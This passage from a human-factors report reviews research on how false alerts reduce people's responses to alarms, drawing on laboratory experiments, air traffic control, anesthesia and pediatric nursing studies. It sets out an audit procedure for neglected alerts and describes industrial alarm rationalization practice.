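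People doing safety-related work would therefore probably ignore a smaller share of alerts at a given PPV than the table shows. But responding in the experiment took only a couple of clicks, while a real response often takes a lot of work. Manzey and colleagues warn that this ease may have inflated compliance at high PPVs, and the same could be true at low ones.

The threshold that Getty and colleagues found also depends on the experiment's payoffs, so a PPV of 0.39 is not a safe minimum for other alerts. They judged that their participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties used. If a slow response counts as no response, switching to quick responses somewhere between PPVs of 0.25 and 0.39 would be correct when a slow response to real danger is 1.6 to 3 times as bad as an unnecessary quick one.

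A supervisor and their organization may weigh false alerts and misses differently, because the work of answering false alerts falls on the supervisor, while much of the harm from a miss may fall on passengers or patients. When misses are much worse than false alerts and nobody can check whether an alert is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to answer every alert, as airlines require pilots to do for collision-avoidance warnings. If the PPV is also above 0.5, they would automate the response, since people would answer nearly all such alerts anyway.

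### Whether false alerts also affect behavior during silence

The effects so far concern compliance, which is how people respond when an alert comes. The distinction between compliance and reliance, which is how people act while the system is silent, goes back to Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Participants in that experiment adjusted their responses only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Meyer later argued that a person making the best use of an alert system should base compliance only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. False alerts would then make people slower to respond to alerts, but people would still get on with other work while the system was silent.

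Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. Eight students had no aid, eight had a perfect one, and two groups of eight had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of those aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

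The students whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Those with a perfect aid took 0.41 seconds, and those whose aid missed failures took 0.37. Misses therefore had no visible effect on compliance. The crucial measurement was tracking error early in each trial, before any failure or alert. It averaged 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with no aid or a perfect one. The gauge was always fine when the aid with false alarms was silent, so the students could safely have kept their eyes on the tracking task, but they seem to have watched the gauge anyway.

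Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone, without separating one type of error from the other. They also suggest that the students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. That would have been sensible, because the aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, and a student tracking in silence could expect to need the gauge within seconds. But all that looking did not make the students' responses faster. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier eye-tracking experiment in a drone simulator, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that experiment drew the pilots' gaze toward the monitored instruments and away from their other tasks.

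An aid that gives an alarm in nine trials out of ten is an extreme case. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested more balanced systems that made both kinds of error. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red or green cue. Two groups had an NPV of 0.9 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95, while the other two had a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers measured how much each cue changed a student's readiness to report a 3, compared with trials without cues.

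Changing the NPV made no difference to compliance, but changing the PPV had a large effect on reliance. At a PPV of 0.75, the students gave the green cues no weight, even though 90% of those cues were correct. The students saw a cue and got feedback in every trial, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses, which counts against the simplest version of the noticeability explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of confidence in the system makes them reluctant to rely on it when it gives no alarm.

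Manzey and colleagues conclude from their results that false alarms affect only compliance, but they acknowledge contrary findings, including those of Dixon and colleagues and a 2009 study by Rice. In their first experiment, students let more than 90% of green lights pass at NPVs of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.86, although the PPVs in those groups were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. But the design made it hard to detect an effect on reliance. The students had nothing to look at during a green light, so they could show doubt only by reworking a container that the system had passed. And because the researchers varied the base rate, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most accurate green lights, which could have offset any loss of reliance. Manzey and colleagues say that they did not design the experiments to settle the question.

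On balance, false alerts probably make people less willing to rely on the absence of an alert when they have something to watch between alerts. Too many false low-confidence alerts could therefore make the supervisor slower to answer them and less able to concentrate on anything else.

False alerts may not always do more harm than misses. In an experiment with a cockpit display of nearby traffic, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the pilots' other task. They concluded that systems that miss events appear harmful and that some increase in false alarms is justified. Dixon and colleagues gave one group a much more lopsided mix of 32 false alarms and no misses.

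### Overall reliability and the 70% limit

Designers sometimes use a rule of thumb that an aid must be at least 70% reliable to be worth having. The rule comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it is right to stay silent.

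The results of Dixon and colleagues at 60% reliability fit the limit fairly well. Students detected failures with a d′ of 3.03 without an aid, 2.04 with an aid that gave false alarms, and 2.61 with an aid that missed failures, though the drop with misses was too small to rule out chance. The two aids were equally reliable, but their alerts had very different PPVs. Of the 72 alarms from the aid with false alarms, 40 were correct, a PPV of 0.56. All 8 alarms from the aid that missed failures were correct, and students agreed with every one.

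Reliability is an even worse guide when failures are rare. The detector from the previous section, which faces 10 failures in 10,000 decisions, is right about 99% of the time but has a PPV of 0.09. A system that never gave an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. In the chemical-plant experiment, reliability works out at 61% to 76% across the five groups, while PPV ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Two of those groups had PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5 but reliabilities of 64% and 67%, so a designer who looked only at reliability would have expected them to behave much the same.

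The terms used in the research add to the confusion. When Bliss and colleagues describe alarms as 50% reliable, they mean that half of the alarms were true, which is a PPV of 0.5. Anyone applying a published limit needs to check which of the two quantities the researchers varied.

### Why responses fall

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for the cry-wolf effect, and the remedy depends on which one is responsible. If people have learned to distrust the alerts, evidence that the system has improved might persuade them to respond again. If they are making sensible use of limited time, the designer has to raise the PPV or make alerts quicker to answer. Habituation is a weakening reaction to any repeated signal, whatever it means, and changing the signal might reverse it for a while. Overload calls for fewer alerts or more staff.

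Wiczorek and Manzey found evidence against distrust as the main reason people respond less as the PPV falls. Response rate had a correlation of 0.65 with perceived PPV but only 0.35 with trust, and trust did not explain the link between perceived PPV and responses. Trust also did not fall steadily with the PPV. It was lowest at a PPV of 0.5, where students answered about half of the alarms, and higher at 0.1, where they ignored most of them. The ratings may have measured predictability, since someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false can predict quite well what an alarm will mean. The study used a single rating scale, so it could have missed other kinds of trust.

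Trust seems to matter more when people can weigh an aid against their own judgment. In Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment, students could see the products as well as the aid's advice. Those who trusted the aid more relied on it more and performed better with it, but their confidence in their own ability had no such effect. Feedback after each decision increased trust in the better aid and led students to use it more. Even with feedback, students still used the poorer aid, which was worse at the task than they were.

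Low trust does not always lead people to ignore alerts. The airport screeners tested by Huegli and colleagues rated their trust in the alarm system at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 48 of its 80 alarms were true. Yet they followed the correct alarms far more often than the incorrect ones, and they found 90% to 93% of the bombs, compared with 75% for the system alone. The screeners could see the X-ray image, so they could use an alarm without trusting it. However, bombs, guns and knives appeared in 24% of the images, many times more often than in real screening, and screeners who almost never see a bomb might be less attentive.

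The idea that people respond to alarms in a way that makes sensible use of their time has better support, including the near-optimal strategies in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. In the chemical plant, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or below completed more orders than those who were busy answering alarms. This account can't be complete, though, because almost half of those low-PPV students kept answering a share of the alarms to their own disadvantage. An experiment could test the account by changing only the penalty for a miss partway through. People who had ignored alarms to save time would change their behavior at once, but people who had learned to distrust the alarms would need new experience first.

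Habituation and the number of alarms don't easily explain the chemical-plant results. The base rates imply that students with a PPV of 0.1 got about 42 alarms per 100 containers and students with a PPV of 0.9 got about 72. The group with the most alarms answered the largest share. The differences between the groups also grew from the first block to the second, whereas habituation alone should have lowered response rates in every group. But each block lasted about 13 minutes, so we can infer little from these results about someone who has heard the same tone for years.

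Extra work from other tasks can strengthen the cry-wolf effect, as Bliss and Dunn (2000) found in a study cited by Manzey and colleagues. In their own fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave students a third task, and the students ignored more alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and answered more of them without checking at 0.7. If the students had simply been too busy to answer, they would have answered fewer alarms at every PPV. Busy people seem to save time by acting on what they already believe about the alerts, so they ignore alerts that are usually false and accept alerts that are usually true. A designer who tests alerts on people with nothing else to do will probably underestimate both tendencies.

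Response times can help separate the mechanisms further. In a drift diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits, one for each possible answer. By fitting the model to people's answers and response times together, researchers can estimate separately how much evidence a person needs for each answer and how fast the evidence builds up. Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it, and that evidence built up faster when the system was right.

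An alarm system's output gives one answer a head start before the person has looked at much else. Experiments that fit the same model at several PPVs (the proportion of alerts that are true) could show what false alerts change. Distrust should reduce the head start, and divided attention should slow the build-up of evidence. Two supervisors who respond equally slowly might therefore need different remedies.

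### Making a forecast for a new alert

The invented system in the first section has a PPV of 0.32 and gives an alert on 45 of its 50 wrong outputs. The closest group in the chemical-plant experiment is the one with a PPV of 0.3. If supervisors have no way to check and treat both mistakes as equally bad, the results for that group translate roughly as follows:

| Supervisor's strategy | Share of the group | Wrong outputs caught, of 50 |
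|---|---|---|
| Ignores nearly all alerts | 5 of 11 | 0 to 4 |
| Answers about 47% of them | 5 of 11 | about 21 |
| Answers nearly all | 1 of 11 | 41 to 45 |

The average is about 15 of the 50, but a designer with one supervisor per shift should plan for the variation between people. Eleven students are weak evidence for the exact shares, and the forecast has to change with the conditions. Supervisors will probably answer more alerts if they know that a miss has very serious consequences, and a heavy workload will probably make them more likely to ignore alerts with a PPV this low. Few are likely to ignore nearly all alerts if they can check each one quickly. The designer can narrow the forecast with a short trial in which supervisors do their normal work, face realistic consequences for both kinds of mistake and get alerts at the expected PPV. Adding extra failures to save time would make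 the response rates misleadingly high.

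## Checking for neglected alerts in air traffic control, cockpits and hospitals

Once an alert is in use, records of real work can show whether supervisors respond to it as the designer predicted. An alert is neglected only if it was true, still needed a response, and got none or one that came too late. Counting unanswered alerts is therefore not enough, because some may have been false or a nuisance, or the supervisor may have dealt with the problem before the alert came.

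Suppose a log contains 1,000 alerts, and supervisors left 600 of them unanswered. A reviewer finds that 520 of the 600 were false, 20 were correct but needed no action, and 50 concerned problems that the supervisors were already fixing. The remaining 10 were neglected. If 90 of the 400 answered alerts also needed a response, the supervisors neglected 10% of the alerts that needed one, although they left 60% of all alerts unanswered.

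### Conflict alerts in en-route control centers

En-route centers control aircraft flying between airports. Their computers project each aircraft's path and give the controller a conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow (a loss of separation). Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the records of 495 such alerts. They used the aircraft's tracks to work out whether each alert was true, how the two paths met and what the controller did. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, but the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centers.

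That variation makes it possible to test whether false alerts lead to neglect. If they do, controllers at the centers with the most false alerts should miss more of the true ones or answer them later. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true, and responses were no slower at those centers. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper by the same team, analyzed 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false, and found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation.

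This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect among these controllers, but it can't rule out a small one. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. Even if controllers had answered them all, the real rate of neglect could be as high as 3/270, or about 1%. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team counted 14,968 conflict alerts at five en-route centers in 68 busy hours. If 55% of those were true, a 1% rate would mean about 80 neglected alerts. Five facilities is also a small number to compare, and even at the best center, 28% of alerts were false. If that rate is enough to slow controllers at every center, a comparison between centers would not reveal it.

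Establishing what a controller did about an alert takes a lot of work. For *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA team (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings to radio and telephone recordings. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each alert for any message about the aircraft involved. Controllers gave no response to 62% of the conflict alerts in en-route centers and 44% of those around airports. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller failing to keep aircraft properly separated.

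Many of the missing responses had explanations other than neglect. About half of the en-route aircraft in conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, whose crews had often agreed their paths with the controller beforehand. Almost a third of the en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, but it takes at least 20 seconds for the controller and pilot to react and the aircraft to change course. Of the aircraft that did get a response to a conflict, 67% got it before the alert.

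The recordings also include responses that don't show up in radar tracks. Of the aircraft that got a response to a conflict, more than 90% got a traffic advisory, a radio message that tells the pilot about another aircraft nearby. Only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. In the companion paper, Wickens and colleagues counted a response only if an aircraft's path changed, so they probably recorded some answered alerts as unanswered. That error would make neglect look more common than it was, so the lack of evidence for neglect is more convincing.

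The two teams nevertheless gave the FAA opposite advice. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithms, while Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Allendoerfer's team estimated that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. That figure includes the 62% of alerts that controllers did not respond to, plus 67% of the remaining 38%, where the controller had acted before the alert.

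The conclusions are compatible, since controllers can answer the alerts that matter even if most alerts are useless to them. But the 87% is probably too high. The calculation counts every unanswered alert as a nuisance if no error followed, even if the controller overlooked a real conflict. Avoiding this mistake would require working out where the aircraft would have gone if nobody had intervened, which Allendoerfer and colleagues considered beyond the scope of their project.

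Controllers sometimes neglect true alerts. In 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, asked the FAA to redesign both kinds of alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that the request followed 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006. In each one, the NTSB had concluded that controllers did not see or hear the alert or did not act on it properly. These investigations show that neglect happens but can't show how often, because alerts that controllers answer correctly don't lead to accident investigations.

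Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the alert system and complied less with its alerts when a conflict was hard to visualize from the aircraft's paths. This suggests looking for neglected alerts first in these conflicts, because controllers are least likely to notice them unaided.

### Alerts that someone has switched off

At about 1:42 a.m. on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about three miles from the airport on Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check it. A ground system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low could have been a last defense, but the FAA had deliberately inhibited it at Guam. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*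 gives "reliability concerns" as the reason.

The FAA (2022) also reproduces the investigators' findings that an alert should have led the tower controller to notify the crew, and the crew to act to avoid the crash. The findings list both the inhibition and the FAA's inadequate quality assurance for the system.

Nobody on Guam ignored an alert that night, so a log of alerts and responses would have shown no neglect. The neglect had happened earlier, when the organization stopped the system from giving the alert. This doesn't contradict the results from the en-route centers, which concern how controllers responded to working alerts. But an audit also has to cover alerts that the system would have given if nobody had inhibited it. The NTSB simulated the low-altitude warning as part of its investigation, and auditors can apply the same method to stored data from any inhibited alert.

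People can also silence an alert informally. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a 1990s accident investigation, which found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. The computer would still have recorded each warning as given.

In cockpits, a missing response is easier to recognize if the procedure specifies what the crew must do. For example, the collision-avoidance system on airliners can issue an instruction to climb, and pilots learn in training when they must follow it. An auditor can compare the instruction with the aircraft's recorded path. The auditor can do the same for a ground-proximity alert if the procedure requires an immediate climb, but must also check whether the crew had begun to climb before the alert.

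Crews could respond correctly to alerts and still do worse on their other tasks, the kind of decline that Dixon and colleagues measured. Colcombe found a similar decline in laboratory tests of alerts about conflicting traffic, so an audit of cockpit alerts should also check how well the crew did their other tasks after each alert. Experiments like these can't show how often airline crews neglect alerts in service.

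### A conflict alert that was almost always false

A control center in West Africa is a more extreme case than any of the American ones. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded there from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert involved and how far apart they were. Only two alerts were valid, a PPV of 0.006.

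Most of the false alerts occurred because the system failed to merge an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft itself broadcast, and so treated one aircraft as two in the same place. This happened in 229 cases. In another 29, the system compared two false positions with no aircraft at either. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. The researchers attribute these largely to controllers who had closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

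The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they usually analyzed a false alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited such alerts because there were so many. Nineteen reported a higher workload, and ten said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation. The whole airspace had less than one alert a day, so the controllers were probably complaining more about the share of alerts that were false than about the number of alerts.

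No incidents occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts and used other alerts that were more accurate and came earlier. But two valid alerts are far too few to show how controllers respond to a real one. The survey asked about usual behavior, and the event data did not include what controllers did after each alert. Fixing the duplicate tracks would be quicker than measuring neglect here, which would require test alerts or many more years of records.

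### Alarms during anesthesia

Anesthetists watch the patient and the monitors at the same time, so they already know what many alarms signal. Seagull and Sanderson (2001), in *Anesthesia alarms in context*, observed responses to audible alarms in four types of surgery. They sorted the alarms into those that required a corrective response, those that were the intended result of a decision, those that staff ignored as a nuisance, and those that served as reminders. The number of alarms depended strongly on the type of surgery and the phase of the operation, and responses also differed between phases.

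An earlier study provides numbers. Watson, Russell and Sanderson (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring*, observed 42 operations at the Royal Adelaide Hospital over two weeks. They recorded 1,358 alarm sounds, of which only 3.4% led the anesthetist to adjust something to change the patient's condition. But almost two thirds of the sounds were repeats of an alarm that had already started. Counting each crossing of an alarm limit once gives 481 cases, and the response rate rises to about 10%:

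| Phase of the operation | Alarm limits crossed | Led to a response |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (putting the patient to sleep) | 125 | 20 (16%) |
| Maintenance | 232 | 29 (12.5%) |
| Emergence (waking the patient) | 124 | 1 (0.8%) |

Staff responded to almost none of the alarms during emergence, but the causes of those alarms make this less worrying. Many came from sensors that staff had disconnected while the patient was waking up. One anesthetist explained that anesthetists usually have their hands full at that point and know the alarms are unimportant. Another knew that a blood-pressure alarm would sound again because the drugs needed time to work. That alarm was correct, but it required no further action because the anesthetist had already treated the problem.

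In one emergency, a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing all began to fall rapidly. The anesthetist had noticed the trend and had a finger ready to silence the alarms before they sounded. In a log, silencing an alarm at once would look the same as carelessly dismissing it. But the silencing also meant that when other monitors reached their limits, they flashed without a sound, and the anesthetist missed them while treating the patient.

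Watson and colleagues also found ten episodes in which the main monitor's alarms were completely silenced for long stretches of an operation. Of ten oxygen and breathing alarms that they judged useful, three got no response. They do not say whether the anesthetist already knew about the problem in those three cases, so it is unclear whether the alarms were neglected.

### Nurses' response times in a children's hospital

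Ward nurses usually look after several patients in different rooms, so they depend on alarms more than anesthetists do. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested whether nurses responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in each room showed the monitor, the patient and every door or window a nurse could look in through.

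Research assistants judged each alarm, and a physician reviewed nearly all of their judgments. An alarm was valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition. It was actionable if it was valid and either led to treatment or a consultation, or should have done so but staff missed or misread it. Without that last condition, a neglected alarm would count as one that needed no action. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid and 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

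The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after each of 647 alarms of potentially critical types, all of which sounded when no clinician was there. For each alarm, they also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours.

| Unit and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters within | 90% within |
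|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0 to 29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30 to 79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0 to 29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30 to 79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, response times rose across the whole distribution. On the ward, the median response time barely changed and was lowest after 80 or more alarms, but by then staff took almost an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of the alarms. An audit that reported only medians would have missed these delays.

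Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but Bonafide and colleagues call it only an association. With so few nurses and patients, they could not adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse who is busy in another room answers late regardless of how many alarms there have been. A nurse may also answer late because they know that a child's sensor keeps slipping and that the child is well. The alarms were also classed as critical by their type, not by the child's condition. If 1% of the ward alarms they timed were actionable, only about four of the 428 were, so the table shows very little about how fast nurses respond when a child needs help.

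A larger follow-up study of 100 children, published in 2017, suggests that nurses often knew which alarms mattered. HealthDay reports that about 0.5% of more than 11,000 alarms were actionable and that delayed responses did not endanger any of the children. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of the shift, which is harder to attribute to good judgment.

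Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than the rest. Experienced nurses may be better at recognizing harmless alarms, or years of such alarms may have made them slower to respond to alarms in general. Comparing the two groups' response times on actionable alarms alone could help distinguish these explanations, but the study included only a few dozen.

In other hospital studies, the result depends strongly on what counts as a response. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten newborns in intensive care for about 2,400 hours. For the typical infant, a nurse was already in the room for 34% of the critical alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds for only 26%. But the most common type of alarm lasted a median of 10 seconds, and nurses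 said that they looked at their handheld devices and the central display before deciding whether to go, a check that a camera in the infant's room can't record.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how long staff in three Swedish hospitals took to confirm alarms. The hospitals recorded 396,011 alarms in all. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. That is almost no effect, but pressing a button to confirm an alarm takes much less effort than walking to a patient, and staff can do it without looking at the patient.

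### Why people at work differ from people in experiments

In the chemical-plant experiment, more than half of the students with a PPV of 0.1 ignored nearly all alarms. Most of the West African controllers said they still analyzed alerts with a far lower PPV. The students had only the alarm to go on, whereas controllers can look at the traffic, and nurses can look at a display or remember how the patient was ten minutes ago. Smith, Mort and colleagues (2003), in *Making monitoring ‘work’*, found from observations and interviews in two British hospitals that anesthetists often "disbelieve" what a monitor shows, which requires another source of information.

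Expertise also changes the PPV that a person faces. Suppose an alert has a PPV of 0.05 overall, but an experienced supervisor can sort the alerts by circumstance into two groups. The first group contains 90% of the alerts, of which 1% are true, and the second contains the other 10%, of which 41% are true. The supervisor can sensibly answer the second group at once and let the first group wait. In the log, this supervisor ignores 90% of all alerts but catches 82% of the true ones. People can't sort alerts this way in an experiment where all alarms look alike.

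Missing a real problem also does far more harm at work, and professionals are accountable for what they do. FAA rules tell controllers to evaluate a conflict alert "without delay", and Allendoerfer and colleagues note that controllers worry about being blamed if they suppress an alert and an error follows. Accountability can also produce responses that only meet a requirement. In their recordings, one controller gave a pilot a low-altitude warning, which a log would record as a prompt response, but said that it came from wrongly set altitudes, adding "but we're required to give it".

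Part of the difference may come from measurement. Experimenters can present hundreds of alerts and know which are true. A field study may contain only a handful, so a real cry-wolf effect can easily go undetected. People at work can also avoid alerts in ways that aren't available in a laboratory, such as turning down the volume or having the alert inhibited.

The supervisor's access to other information is probably the best guide to which results apply to low-confidence alerts. A supervisor who can see the problem without the alert is in a position like a controller's, while one who has only the alert is closer to the students. This is consistent with the controllers' weaker compliance when conflicts were hard to visualize.

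### An audit procedure

1. Choose the sample before looking at the responses. Allendoerfer and colleagues picked the sectors and hours with the most alerts, which is efficient but says little about quiet periods. Add some ordinary hours chosen at random.

2. Log when each alert started and ended, what type it was and how doubtful the machine's score was. Log what the supervisor did and looked at from several minutes before the alert until the problem ended, and what other work was under way. Include alerts that someone silenced or inhibited, and failures that raised no alert. Synchronize the clocks, because a few seconds can decide whether an action came before an alert. One of the FAA team's tapes drifted by ten seconds an hour.

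3. Label each alert by asking whether the condition was present, whether it called for action, and whether the supervisor had already acted. An alarm log alone is rarely enough. The hospital team behind *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that its archive showed which alarms had ended by themselves but not whether a nurse had helped the infant first. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer. APSF (2019) describes a useful extra category, the inopportune alarm, which may signal a condition that is still far in the future.

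4. Have two people label the alerts separately from written rules. For the first two questions, hide the supervisor's response from them, or they will tend to assume that an ignored alert was unimportant. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, reached 95% agreement between nurses who labeled 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with a set protocol.

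5. Take only the true alerts that still needed a response, and calculate the share that got none or got one too late to prevent harm. Check that each response dealt with the problem and did not just dismiss the alert. Report the slowest quarter and the slowest tenth of responses as well as the median.

6. Compare how the same supervisors respond to these alerts after many recent false alerts and after few, at similar workloads. Then compare sites or alert types with different PPVs, and cases that supervisors could see for themselves with cases that they could not. If only false alerts go unanswered more often, the supervisors are telling them apart. If responses to the needed alerts also get slower or rarer, false alerts are the likely cause.

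7. Work out what the sample can rule out. By the 3/n estimate used earlier, a sample with no neglect has to contain 60 alerts that needed a response to rule out a rate above 5%. On a ward where 1% of alarms are actionable, that means labeling about 6,000 alarms. When the records can't supply enough, planted test prompts can fill the gap.

8. Read the incident reports, ask supervisors which alerts they silence and why, and inspect the equipment. After the discovery of the taped-over loudspeaker, the FAA ordered its managers to check that the speakers worked and that nobody had muted them.

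## Removing alerts that need no action

An audit shows the designer which alerts were false, required no action, or came after the supervisor had already dealt with the problem. Refineries and chemical plants have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since one control system can have thousands of alarms, and their engineers have developed a procedure for reducing that number.

Most of the guidance on removing alerts that need no action is in two documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, first published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of EEMUA 191 to an earlier report for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE).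 HSE inspectors may look for evidence that a plant follows the guide or something equally effective.

### Deciding whether an alert should exist

AIChE's *Nuisance Alarms and the Boy Who Cried Wolf* explains that, under ISA-18.2, an alarm should signal only an abnormal situation that the operator must respond to in order to prevent a consequence. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm needs a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

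Low-confidence alerts often fail these tests. An alert that only reports uncertainty doesn't define a response, so the designer has to specify what the supervisor should do, such as compare the output with the original document or stop the machine. A doubtful word in a passage that nobody will use has no consequence. An alert two seconds before a crash comes too late if the supervisor needs five seconds to respond. Information that fails a test can still go into a log or onto a screen that people consult when they want it. EEMUA's guide has separate categories for events and prompts, so a plant can keep the information without sounding an alarm.

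Engineers call the review of every alarm against such tests "rationalization". IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes it as the work of a team of experts from several disciplines, led by a facilitator. For each alarm, the team decides whether to keep it, gives it a priority and records the reasons. The record is important because existing plants often have alarms whose purpose is unclear. Before changing the system, the team can use the alarms from the past month or year to calculate how many the operators would have received under the new rules. A designer with stored confidence scores can make the same calculation for alerts in an afternoon.

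Reviewing all of a plant's alarms takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that a plant in reasonable shape start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and for no good reason. At one industrial site, Snelgar examined the worst alarms over six months and identified improvements that could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

During rationalization, the team may delete an alarm that somebody needs, and asking one experienced operator is a weak safeguard. Atkinson had 13 qualified operators go through the same simulated plant upset and place each of 28 alarms in one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". For one alarm, five operators said it required action, three said it required a check, four said they had merely noted it, and one called it a nuisance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance, their agreement was 0.18, and that of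 six operators in a second exercise was 0.20. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The team should therefore ask several supervisors and settle disagreements by working out what would happen if nobody responded. It should also look for safety studies that rely on the alarm. Atkinson notes that such studies often assume a human response with a reliability figure of 0.1, without any real justification, and the figure is wrong if the alarm no longer exists.

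### Milford Haven and the recommended rates

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A five-hour barrage of alarms also made the operators' response less effective.

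In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. In a later experiment, experienced operators spent 19 to 26 seconds on each alarm. At that pace, two people splitting the alarms evenly would have needed 44 minutes to an hour for all 275. However much the operators trusted the system, they could not have examined every alarm to find the important ones.

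The industry's name for this is an alarm flood. IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of when one starts, and counts it as over when the rate drops below five. Its targets draw on EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
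| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | under 1% | more than 5% |

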